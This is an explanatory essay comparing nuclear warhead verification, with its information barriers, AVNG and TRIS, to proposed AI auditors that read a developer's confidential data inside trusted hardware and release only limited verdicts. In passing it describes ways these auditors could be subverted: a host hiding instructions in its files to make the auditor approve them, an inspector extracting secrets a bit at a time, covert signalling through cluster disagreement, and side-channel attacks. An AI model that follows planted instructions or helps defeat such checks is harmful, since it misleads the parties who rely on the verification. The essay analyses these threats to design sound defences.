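# Information barriers and unattended monitoring in nuclear verification as models for AI auditors

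## The host, the inspector and the equipment between them

Nuclear verification is the practice of checking whether states keep their agreements on nuclear weapons and nuclear material. It uses declarations, satellites, inspections and instruments, and for most of its history it has dealt with things that outsiders may look at, such as missile silos, submarines and reactor fuel. Warheads are harder to verify. Suppose a state has promised to dismantle a warhead and presents foreign inspectors with a sealed container that it says holds the warhead. The state will not open the container, because the weapon's design is among its closest secrets. The inspectors cannot simply believe the declaration, because the container might hold other radioactive material while the warhead sits in a bunker elsewhere. Hoibraten (2011) writes in *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration* that it is hard to tell inspectors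 enough to satisfy them without spreading knowledge of how to build weapons.

Engineers have tried to solve this problem with an instrument that measures the object, hides the measurement and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no. *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, by Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, dates the idea to the 1980s. Some AI researchers now propose a similar arrangement for agreements on AI, in which an AI model reads a developer's confidential records and returns a limited verdict. How far the nuclear experience applies to AI depends on the kind of work it came from, and much of that work did not involve warheads.

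### Why the treaties counted missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear arsenals for decades without measuring any warheads under a treaty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the negotiators' aims, which were to rule out a disarming surprise attack and to keep the arms race steady. Because a warhead in storage cannot take part in a surprise attack, the treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers. They covered warheads only through counting rules, which set how many warheads each missile or bomber was counted as carrying. It helped that missiles are large and that satellites can see their silos.

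Even the later treaties, with inspectors on the ground, followed this pattern. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspectors carried radiation detectors under New START and its predecessor START but used them, as Reinhardt and colleagues point out, to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear.

This will not work for small arsenals. Mayhew and colleagues compare a hidden tenth of 4,000 warheads with a hidden tenth of 100, and note that after complete disarmament one or two undetected warheads could matter strategically. Warheads are also much smaller than missiles, so satellites help less and inspectors have to come closer. Laboratories have built systems that measure warheads without revealing secret information about them. Some of these systems are fairly mature, but no treaty has used one yet. There is also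 no treaty in which to try one at present, because the last agreement between the two largest nuclear powers has expired and nothing has replaced it.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

The law would limit even a host that wanted to show inspectors more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article I, as published in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, binds those states not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article II, the states without weapons promise not to seek or receive such assistance.

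Neither article mentions design information. The bar on disclosing it follows from the word "assist", since a state that shows foreign inspectors how its warhead is put together has helped their government towards building one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom on joint research into warhead dismantlement, also holds that unrestricted access to warheads would breach the obligations of both sides. An inspector from a non-nuclear state who learns too much has therefore put his or her own government in breach as well.

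The treaty's clause on assistance concerns only non-nuclear-weapon states, so if American inspectors were to examine a Russian warhead, the main obstacle would be Russian secrecy. Carlson (2019), writing on multilateral participation in disarmament, also observes that several aspects of the work involve no sensitive information. The treaty becomes a constraint when somebody has to establish what is in the container.

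### Two assurances that pull against each other

The host is the party whose warhead, facility or data centre is inspected, and the inspector is the party that wants assurance of compliance. The host needs certification, the process that assures it that the equipment is safe to operate near explosives and fissile material and cannot reveal secrets. The inspector needs authentication, the process that assures it that the equipment works as agreed and that its data are genuine.

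Checking whether the object in the container is a genuine warhead is a separate task, most clearly called warhead confirmation. Much of the literature calls it "warhead authentication", which causes confusion because "authentication" also refers to checking equipment. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, for example, uses "device authentication" for checking the object. It uses "equipment authentication" for joint approval by the host and inspector that an instrument meets its specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and performs only agreed tasks. This second term therefore also covers certification.

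The host's certification and the inspector's authentication of the same machine conflict in practice. Suppose a box has a radiation detector and two lamps, green if the container holds the material that the host declared and red if it does not. If the host builds the box, the inspector has to worry about a hidden switch that turns the lamp green for any container. If the inspector builds it, the host has to worry about a hidden memory that stores the full measurement for the inspector to take home. Each side can ask to examine the other's box, but a technician who opens it to look for a hidden memory can also install a hidden switch. Whoever handles the box last has the advantage, so after the host has certified it, the inspector will want to authenticate it again, and then the host will want to certify it again. The problem gets worse once the box has measured a real warhead, because the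 host then has good reason never to let it leave.

Norway and the United Kingdom faced a simple form of this problem in June 2009, when they rehearsed the dismantlement of a mock weapon with a cobalt-60 source at its core. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and the United Kingdom the non-nuclear inspector. By their account, the host supplied all the instruments for the high-security area, and its staff were to take the measurements and fix the seals while the inspectors supervised. Nobody authenticated the host's equipment. The players treated that step as already done, which was reasonable because the rehearsal had other purposes. In a real inspection, a green lamp on unauthenticated equipment would have given the inspectors no more assurance than the host's word.

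The two governments' later paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports that authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, was elaborate and slow. It also distinguishes trust, which concerns beliefs about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. States may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice cheating. On this account, verification has to produce confidence at any level of trust, so it cannot rely on an instrument that one side must take on faith.

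An honest box does not end the conflict either. Reinhardt and colleagues express the host's ideal as an equation:

p(X | Y) = p(X)

The reading the inspector sees, Y, should not change the inspector's beliefs about the secret, X. This holds exactly only when X and Y are statistically independent, which is hard to arrange when both are facts about the same object.

The team tested this on a simulated item containing caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, whose identity the host wants to hide. The instrument counts gamma rays within a band of energies and reports only "valid" or "invalid". With one fairly wide range of acceptable counts, the verdict could reveal nearly 0.8 bits of information about the second isotope, out of a possible 1 bit, in the worst case, where the inspector's prior knowledge makes the answer as revealing as possible. For example, an inspector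 who had already narrowed the contents down to a cobalt item that passes and a yttrium item that fails could identify the isotope from the verdict. Even a one-word answer therefore has to be checked for how much it reveals. A narrower range leaked very little and still gave the inspector some information about whether the item was genuine, but the team caution that this result depends on their particular detector and objects.

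### Two nuclear traditions

Nuclear experience with such problems comes from two places, and they support different conclusions.

Most work on warhead verification has been research. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo from the London organisation VERTIC, describes studies and exercises from an American field test in 1967, through experiments on the Black Sea in the 1980s, to the British and Norwegian work. In all of them, the inspectors' need for confidence conflicted with the secrecy around weapons and the plants that handle them. These researchers have thought unusually hard about equipment that two adversaries must share, but largely in settings where nobody was really trying to cheat and no state had staked its security on the outcome.

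The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and instruments, known as safeguards, to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency uses inspectors, seals and cameras in ordinary plants every day. Iraq cheated by running a clandestine weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and the programme's discovery in 1991 led the agency's members to widen the inspectors' powers. But the secrets at stake in safeguards are comparatively mild. Mayhew and colleagues note that data protection there is mostly meant to prevent the theft of intellectual property, such as a plant's process design, and seldom to guard national security.

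As a precedent, warhead research can show that a method works on a test object and where mutual trust in the equipment breaks down, but not that a state would rely on the method. Safeguards provide evidence of what hosts will tolerate for decades in a working facility and how inspectors ensure that remote equipment remains trustworthy, though they don't establish that a host would accept the same equipment beside a weapon. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 tried to combine the two fields. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on bringing surplus weapons material under the agency's inspection without exposing classified properties, but the project lost political momentum while questions about equipment authentication were still open.

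### The same problem with AI

In an agreement on AI, the host is a developer or the state behind it. It holds model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model), source code and computer logs, and it will not show them. The inspector is a rival that wants to know whether the host kept a rule. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilisation figures, network traffic and details of the training workload. It could also learn from these how fast the host can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Some of these secrets are commercial, like those of a safeguarded plant, and some are closer to those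 of a warhead. Unlike in the nuclear case, no counterpart of Articles I and II obliges the host to refuse, so the parties are freer to bargain over what to disclose. But a leak could give away more, because a copy of the weights is the complete model, while a leaked nuclear measurement only helps somebody design a weapon.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is apparently the first close study of nuclear verification as a model for AI treaties. Baker reviewed non-proliferation treaties, American and Soviet or Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests, and found that the strongest verification system in each group had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors did fail. Early safeguards, for example, focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker argued from this record that verifying compliance with rules on large-scale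 AI training, through the chips used, could become about as hard as tasks that nuclear verifiers had already managed.

The argument holds only if somebody first develops secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways to inspect the hardware, and if states set up an early, incomplete system that they can tighten later. These conditions matter because the successes in Baker's record came from counting missiles, accounting for civil material and listening for explosions. A check on confidential computing looks more like inspecting the sealed container, and the record contains no example of a treaty using that kind of inspection.

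Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, doubt that the comparison should guide policy at all, for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Second, AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few states can withhold from everyone else. Chips come closest, but they are smuggled. Third, a state either has the bomb or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. They mainly caution that the nuclear frame leads governments to overestimate how far they can control the spread of models, and draws effort away from standards bodies and sector-specific rules that would do more good.

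This is a strong objection to a non-proliferation regime for AI. It has less force against an agreement between two parties that already have the technology and want to check on each other, because the scarcity of plutonium doesn't affect whether an inspector can trust a green lamp. Scarcity does matter for completeness, since even a perfect check of the declared chips is worth much less if a developer can train a model on undeclared ones.

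*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and found that many of their uses of it do not require the two fields to be alike. Researchers take from it a vocabulary, warnings about what fails, and a wider sense of what governments might agree to. Finding that a nuclear method would not work for AI is also a result. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic" because some arms treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, which may be absent from an AI race that one side expects to win outright. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, from KHK RWTH Aachen, adds that the non-proliferation regime adopted the instruments that states would agree to, which were not always the most foolproof. The devices that hosts rejected are therefore as much a part of the evidence for designers of AI auditors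 as the devices that worked.

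## AI auditors that read confidential records and return a limited verdict

An AI auditor does much the same job as the box with two lamps. The box compares a count of gamma rays with a fixed threshold, whereas the auditor is an AI model that has to interpret code, logs or documents. Researchers have published a handful of designs since January 2025. Their papers usually call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

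Four of the designs have working prototypes: the trusted model environment, Auditor in a box, Agentic Witnessing, and an inspector agent by Hausenloy and Li. Two exist only on paper. The Trusted Capable Model Environment is the earliest of the designs, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposed an auditing environment with three separately trusted computers. No treaty is known to have used any of the designs.

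### A model as the trusted third party

In an old cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to learn which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. If both trusted the same accountant, they could tell her their figures and she would name the richer one. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how they could compute the answer together without an accountant and without revealing their figures. Methods of this kind, called secure multi-party computation, require a question stated as an exact mathematical function, such as which of two numbers is larger. The question "does this code do what the developer claims?" is not such a function.

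In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose bringing back the accountant, with an AI model in the role. They call this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the allowed inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers of limited size, and the only possible outputs would be "first" and "second".

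The parties can rely on the environment only if the model retains nothing from one use to the next, so that one party's data cannot surface in an answer to somebody else. They must agree in advance where information may flow, and must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be capable of the task and free of hidden flaws, and the proposal assumes that earlier vetting has established both.

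Shumailov and colleagues imagine an open model built as a physical chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They place it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, cut the power between sessions to erase its memory, and let out only a number from one to ten. This closely resembles the nuclear instruments known as information barriers, which show only a yes or a no.

The parties give up mathematical proof in exchange for flexibility. A cryptographic protocol is secure as long as a mathematical problem is hard, whereas this environment is secure as long as the model is good and its enclosure holds. Shumailov and colleagues think that part of this gap is permanent, because nobody can translate a loosely worded question into an exact function and then prove that the model computed it correctly. In return, the parties no longer depend on an intermediary's honesty,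 but on the model's ability and on restrictions that they can, at least in principle, inspect.

### What a trusted execution environment does

Most of the later designs put the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor. The processor encrypts that part's memory and stops other software, including the machine owner's operating system, from reading it. The host and the inspector can therefore send data to a computer whose protected memory neither can read.

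They also need to know what the computer is running, and for this they use a procedure called remote attestation. The processor calculates a hash of the code, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the code. It then signs the hash with a secret key held in the hardware. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the result as:

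attestation = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party chooses for each request, so that the machine's owner cannot replay an old attestation. The checking party verifies the signature with a public key and compares the hash with that of the code it expects. A match establishes which code is running, but the parties have to read the code first to find out whether it does what they want.

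A match also means little to a party that distrusts the chip's maker. This is a serious problem for states, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of verification through features built into AI chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that Nvidia places two kinds of attack outside the scope of its confidential computing: advanced physical attacks and advanced side-channel attacks, which read secrets from traces such as timing or power use. A host that keeps the machine in its own building would be well placed to try both.

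It is also hard to guarantee that an AI auditor retains nothing between uses. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to guarantee this, so operators had to isolate the chips and turn them off and on again.

### A model that answers in sentences

Duddu and He built a working system like the one Shumailov and colleagues had described, which they call a trusted model environment. They found that running a model in a trusted execution environment is not enough to keep secrets safe, because the model's answers can reveal them. For example, a questioner might ask it to repeat the document it has just read.

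Training against simulated attacks teaches the model to resist requests to quote sensitive passages word for word. A separate module then checks each answer and paraphrases any that still contains sensitive information.

The parties give the model private documents, lists or databases, and the questions and answers are in ordinary language. For instance, three parties could each submit a list of the drugs they prescribe and learn only which classes of drug with a bleeding risk appear on every list. When a question concerns a database, the model reads every record in turn, because if it went straight to the relevant one, the server's owner could tell which record mattered.

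Duddu and He tested the prototype on these kinds of tasks against attackers who knew the defences and adapted to them. They report accuracy close to that of the unprotected model, negligible leakage and low overhead. On other tasks, the added defences lowered the model's accuracy by less than six percentage points. By comparison, they estimate that running a language model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one).

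These results are encouraging for hospitals or banks, but they are less informative about rival states. The secrets in the tests were typically specific items, such as names or places. A developer's most valuable secret may be a training method, which a good paraphrase would reveal as surely as a quotation. All parties must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks from their threat model. Designs meant for more hostile parties let the model output much less.

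### Auditor in a box

Auditor in a box is an open-source prototype from 2026 whose output can be as little as a single yes or no. It runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine, in a trusted execution environment on commercially available hardware.

Suppose an AI company has promised not to train on its customers' private messages, and an outside inspector wants to check every week that it is keeping the promise. The check could run as follows.

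1. The two sides write a plan. It lists the inputs, such as the text that went into the week's training, and every step of the computation, which may be a piece of Python code or a prompt to the model. The prompt might ask whether a batch of text contains private messages between customers. The plan also fixes the output, here a "yes" if the model flags any batch and otherwise a "no".
2. Both sides sign the plan, and each uses attestation to confirm that the machine is running the published code.
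3. The company encrypts its training text with a key that only the trusted execution environment can undo, and sends it in.
4. The model reads the text batch by batch and answers the prompt each time.
5. A short conventional program combines the answers and releases one bit.

The last step is the most valuable part of the design because an ordinary program does the filtering, so each run can output at most one bit even if an attacker has complete control of the model. A year of weekly checks outputs at most 52 bits. The company still has to consider what the inspector could learn from each answer, just as Reinhardt and colleagues had to examine their detector's "valid" and "invalid" results. But it can do so before it signs, because it already knows the exact question.

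A plan can also restrict the inspector. In one sample plan, an AI company monitors its customers' conversations for dangerous uses. The model first compares the company's monitoring prompt with the published policy and rejects the prompt if it goes beyond that policy. Without this step, customers could not tell whether the company was searching for bioweapons or for political opinions, because the same software can search for either.

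The model will sometimes be wrong, and a false "yes" would accuse the company of breaking its promise, so the design includes an appeals process. The company has a limited time to submit evidence that clears it. This can be additional context, such as a record showing that the flagged messages are invented dialogues from a purchased dataset, or a second question that both sides accept as equivalent to the first. The model assesses the appeal inside the trusted execution environment, where the inspector cannot see the evidence, using prompts that both sides have signed. A public ledger records every appeal, so if a company keeps rewording its submission until one passes, the earlier rejections are visible.

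The argument for this process is that some evidence would always disprove a false accusation, and the accused party has the records and the motive to find it. If so, the parties can set the model to flag too much, which reduces the risk of missing a violation, and correct the errors on appeal.

The argument is weaker than it looks because an innocent company may have no document showing that it did not do something, and a guilty one may forge a document that the model cannot tell from a real one. The ledger also undermines the one-bit limit. When an appeal succeeds, the model writes a few words for the public record on what changed, such as the correction of a misspelled name. The model has read the secrets, so the parties would have to limit those words as strictly as the verdict.

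A bigger gap is in the third step, where the company decides which text to send. Attestation proves that the agreed code ran on the data it received, but not that the company trained on nothing else. To address this, the design has a human evaluator work inside the company for a time, with access to its systems. The evaluator decides which questions are worth asking, checks that the box receives data from the real training system, and returns periodically to check again. This should help, but it gives a person access to the records that the box was supposed to keep from outsiders.

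The prototype runs sample plans from beginning to end in a real trusted execution environment. Its public demonstration is suitable for experiments but not for regular use.

### Agentic Witnessing

Some questions are too broad to answer with a single yes or no. For these, *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) lets the inspector ask a series of smaller questions and build the answer from the replies. Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

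The system has three programs. The host's program holds the confidential files and hands them over on request. The auditor is a language model that has access to those files and runs in a trusted execution environment. The inspector's program, also based on a language model, breaks the broad question into narrow ones and decides what to ask next. The auditor can answer each question only with True, False, Unsure or Error, without an explanation, and a fixed filter blocks anything else. The host and the inspector must both trust the auditor's code, which is public, and the hardware it runs on.

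An inspector could abuse even these answers by asking for a secret key one digit at a time. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. An answer chosen from four possibilities carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most:

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits

One session can reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to disclose a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. But four sessions would allow up to 320 bits. In Rowstron's own tests, 7 of 21 audits needed more than 40 questions in all, and the longest needed 54. A host would have to limit the total number of bits revealed over the whole life of an agreement.

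The design also ties the verdict to particular files. Before the audit, the host's program makes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record now so that somebody can check it later without seeing it now. It does so by hashing every file and signing the list. If the host then changes a file, its hash no longer matches and the audit stops. Each later exchange between auditor and host adds a link to a chain of hashes:

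Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's request for data, aᵢ is the host's reply and Hᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, so nobody can later remove or rewrite an exchange without breaking the chain.

None of this stops the host from hiding instructions in its files for the auditor to approve them. Rowstron accepts that the auditor has to read whatever is there, and relies on the signed record as proof of the attempt. That proof may deter a company that could end up in court. It would deter a state less, because only the host can decrypt the full record, and no court could easily make a state do so.

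Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers and their accompanying code, treating the code as secret. The inspector's program had to determine whether the code implemented the paper and produced its results, whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

For the first two questions, 37 of the 42 answers were the expected "yes", and the other five also seemed right when Rowstron checked them by hand. He then gave the inspector's program the wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers became "no". The system had also found a real discrepancy in his own work, when a draft of the paper described query limits he had not yet programmed.

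The answers to the remaining three questions were less reliable. These questions concern only the code, so swapping the paper should have made no difference, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron gives the share as under 20%, but it is 29%. He found that most of the changed verdicts were borderline. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, since inspectors might otherwise repeat an audit until they got the answer they wanted.

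As a further check, Rowstron had Google's Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, examine the same code with full access. It agreed with all 42 answers on the first two questions and disputed 11 of the other 63, though in a few of those cases it disputed only the reasoning. This is weak confirmation because both systems used the same Google model.

In one disputed case, the auditor correctly reported that a project called StreamBox did not implement its paper, but then reported that the code seemed complete, although the assistant found that the source files were empty shells. The auditor starts each question afresh, while the assistant could use its earlier findings. Statelessness protects the host's secrets, but here it seems to have kept the auditor from making an obvious inference.

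The prototype does not yet provide the confidentiality described in the design. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he simulated the trusted execution environment. The auditor also sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model on Google's servers, so a real host would have had to trust Google with parts of its code. The design allows for a small model inside the trusted execution environment instead, though it would be less capable.

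### An inspector that reads telemetry

An auditor may not need to see code or text. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector agent that works from telemetry, the measurements that computers produce about their own operation. Cankaya surveys their work in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI. The agent is Anthropic's model Claude with some supporting software. It receives a record of power use, processor activity, memory, clock speeds and temperature, and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it relied on. In a demonstration, it classified workloads by model size and as either training or inference, which is the use of a finished model.

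Telemetry reveals less than source code and might be enough for an agreement that only limits large training runs. It could not settle the question about customers' messages, because a chip draws no more power for private text than for public text. The agent's answers are also longer than a yes or a no, and an inspector could learn something about how the host runs its data centre from the list of signals cited. Both sides would have to trust Anthropic's model, whose weights are not public, and whoever supplies the measurements.

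### Three computers that have to agree

Whoever supplies the data and hardware has a strong advantage in all of these designs. Cankaya's paper, a working draft that invites corrections, tries to remove this advantage. It assumes that the host and the inspector are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that each will cheat if it expects to go undetected. Cankaya therefore does not expect commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, or even their own, so the design does not require a processor that both sides trust.

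The auditing environment contains at least three small clusters of computers, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The clusters use different hardware and software from different supply chains, and each is cut off from outside networks. All are kept under guard in the host's data centre, so the confidential data never leave the building. The installation might fill as few as three server racks.

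Devices on the host's network send the inspector commitments to the traffic that passes through them. The inspector later picks some of these commitments at random, so the host cannot choose the evidence. The host must then supply the original data to the auditing environment, which gives all three clusters the same copy. Each cluster checks that the data match the commitments and repeats the computation the host says it ran. It then screens the result for violations, if necessary with an inspector agent like that of Hausenloy and Li. The environment releases a verdict only if the clusters agree. If there is no violation, the output can be just a list of the commitments they checked.

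If the host's data are missing or do not match the commitment, the host has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the host may have lied about the workload or there may be a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate when the clusters give different results. An inspector's cluster could be set up to give a different result as a signal, since even a blocked verdict conveys one bit, so the parties need to agree on how many such differences they will tolerate.

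In this design, both sides have to inspect only simple physical parts, such as enclosures and glass fibres that split a beam of light in two. The splitters let the host see exactly what the inspector's cluster sends out. The host's equipment converts the message into electricity and back into light to remove signals hidden in the light itself. Another splitter lets the inspector's cluster confirm that the host has not changed the message. The paper cites CIVET and TRIS, two nuclear information barriers, as precedents for equipment that processes sensitive evidence and restricts what the inspector sees.

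For the question about customers' messages, this arrangement would make it much harder for the company to submit a clean set of training text and hide the real one. However, it suits inference better than training. The devices would mostly monitor the links that carry requests and answers. To monitor a training run, they would have to enclose a much larger part of the data centre or capture much faster internal traffic. Cankaya also mentions that zero-knowledge proofs, which show a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the auditing environment if they become efficient enough.

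Requiring the clusters to agree protects against one side tampering with a machine, but less well against a model's mistakes. If all three clusters run the same model, a text that misleads one will mislead the others, and they will agree on the wrong verdict. If they run different models, they will sometimes give different answers to questions of judgement even without tampering, as the shifting answers in Rowstron's tests suggest, and every disagreement blocks the verdict and triggers an investigation. The design therefore works best for questions with an exact answer, such as whether a particular model produced a particular output.

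Cankaya is also much stricter than Rowstron about leaks. Rowstron treats 80 bits per session as harmless because an inspector cannot rebuild a key or a model from them. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter when the inspector's programmable machines handle the host's model weights and customer data. How much a leaked bit matters depends on what the inspector already knows, and the two sides are unlikely to agree on that in advance.

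Nobody has yet built the complete auditing environment. Cankaya leaves open how to install the clusters, power them and load new software without giving either side a chance to interfere. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be able to circumvent checks based on chips and monitoring devices until there is substantial progress on such problems. They call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to break the equipment.

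## How an information barrier turns a secret measurement into a yes or no

In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) imagined an impartial expert who can search a vehicle without restriction for forbidden warheads, reports a single bit (contraband or no contraband) and then loses all memory of the visit. Sastre, who worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, thought two hostile states could both accept such an inspector in principle, but considered the scenario hopelessly unrealistic. His practical version replaced the expert with an automatic instrument that takes whatever measurements the question requires, displays only what both sides have agreed to and retains nothing afterwards.

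Engineers later used the term "information barrier" for the equipment and procedures that stand between a secret measurement and its display. American laboratories built two influential examples, CIVET and TRIS. A Russian institute built another, AVNG, to a design it had developed with the United States and the IAEA.

### From radiation to a lamp

AVNG determines whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds an agreed threshold. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) sets out the design, and *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues) describes the finished machine.

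Each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. Inside the machine, a crystal of very pure germanium turns each gamma ray it absorbs into an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. Electronics convert the pulses into numbers and count how many fall at each energy, producing a spectrum, a graph whose peaks identify the isotopes present. From this point on, the machine holds secret data. Cliff and colleagues report that British scientists who measured their own country's warheads concluded that somebody might be able to work out the design from such data.

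The software first checks for plutonium's peaks. It then finds the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 by comparing their radiation in a narrow band near 640 kiloelectronvolts. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, and the parties agreed that the ratio had to be below 0.1.

The spectrum is a poor guide to mass, because plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior. The machine therefore also counts neutrons, using 164 tubes of helium-3 gas. Atoms of plutonium-240 split spontaneously and often release two or more neutrons at once. From the rate at which neutrons arrive in bunches, the software estimates the mass of plutonium-240. In simplified form, it then calculates:

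total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ plutonium-240's share of the total

For example, if 6.6% of the plutonium is plutonium-240, then 231 grams of plutonium-240 would mean 3.5 kilograms of plutonium in total. The finished machine compares the total with a threshold of 2 kilograms.

A fibre-optic cable carries the three yes-or-no results to a panel outside, where three pairs of red and green lamps display them, so each measurement releases at most three bits. The design keeps the spectrum, the neutron counts and the calculated mass in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

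### Keeping the rest inside

Working electronics emit faint radio signals, which a hidden receiver could pick up. AVNG's detectors and computers therefore stand in a shielded room, with only the control panel outside. The shielding also blocks incoming signals, which a cheating host could otherwise use to trigger a false result. The design allows as few connections through the barrier as possible, and each can carry only the agreed signals in one direction.

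The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), developed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, separates secret from non-secret data more strictly. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two physically identical computers in a welded steel case, with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the spectrum, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Apart from a few exchanges of cryptographic data before any secret measurement, they can exchange only whole numbers. For each number it receives, the black computer displays a fixed, stored message, so a fault in the red computer alone cannot put part of a spectrum on the screen.

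The AVNG design has no hard drives, because permanent storage would let an inspector carry data away, and its software sits on chips that the machine cannot rewrite. Sastre wondered whether even the battery for a computer's clock should be removed. He also wanted every measurement to last a fixed time, because an instrument that stopped as soon as it had enough counts would reveal how radioactive the object was. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reproduces an American design with a tungsten iris that opens and closes in front of the detector, so nobody outside knows how much of the object's radiation gets through.

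If someone opens the enclosure during a secret measurement, a device called a security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. The power stays off until the operators take the machine out of its secure mode.

In the other mode, open mode, the object in the machine is not secret, so inspectors may see all the data and check that the lamps agree with the measurements. But this check is worthless if the host has rigged the machine to behave differently in secure mode. Langner and colleagues therefore specified that the measuring computers should receive no signal indicating which mode they are in. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that the finished machine relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems did, which presumably left inspectors more code to check.

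An information barrier hides so much that faults are hard to find. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information, and they spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested adding a separate display, behind another one-way barrier, that would show error codes only to the host.

### What attributes can establish

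AVNG uses the attribute method, which tests an object against agreed thresholds. The method's main advantage is that the parties can calibrate the machine with ordinary plutonium samples whose properties both sides know. They do not need a real weapon component for comparison. Such a component would be difficult to provide because an inspector could not independently check that it was genuine without learning its secrets.

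The thresholds test only the material, which isn't enough to establish that an object is a warhead. A 3.5-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium would turn all three lamps green. Anderson and colleagues describe a similarly modest aim for the British programme. An inspector should be reasonably confident that the container holds enough sufficiently pure fissile material to make it probable that some kind of nuclear weapon is inside.

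How much a state gains by presenting a lump of plutonium instead of a warhead component depends on the agreement. If it has promised to give up a quantity of weapons plutonium, it gains little, since it loses the plutonium either way. If it has promised to dismantle 100 warheads and has plenty of spare plutonium, it could present 100 lumps and keep the warheads.

Genuine items can also fail. Some warheads might contain less plutonium than the threshold, and heavily shielded containers can greatly reduce and change the radiation that reaches the detectors, as Langner and colleagues warn. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, examine how well different techniques work when the inspector does not fully know how an item is built, as is usual with a warhead. The parties could lower the mass threshold so that no genuine item fails,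 but smaller fakes would then pass. A threshold just below the true mass would exclude more fakes but reveal roughly what that mass is.

### The problem of the genuine reference item

In the template method, the parties record the radiation signature of an item they accept as genuine and compare later items with it, instead of setting thresholds for individual properties. The signature can include secret features, so a lump of plutonium of the right mass and purity should fail if its spectrum differs from a warhead's.

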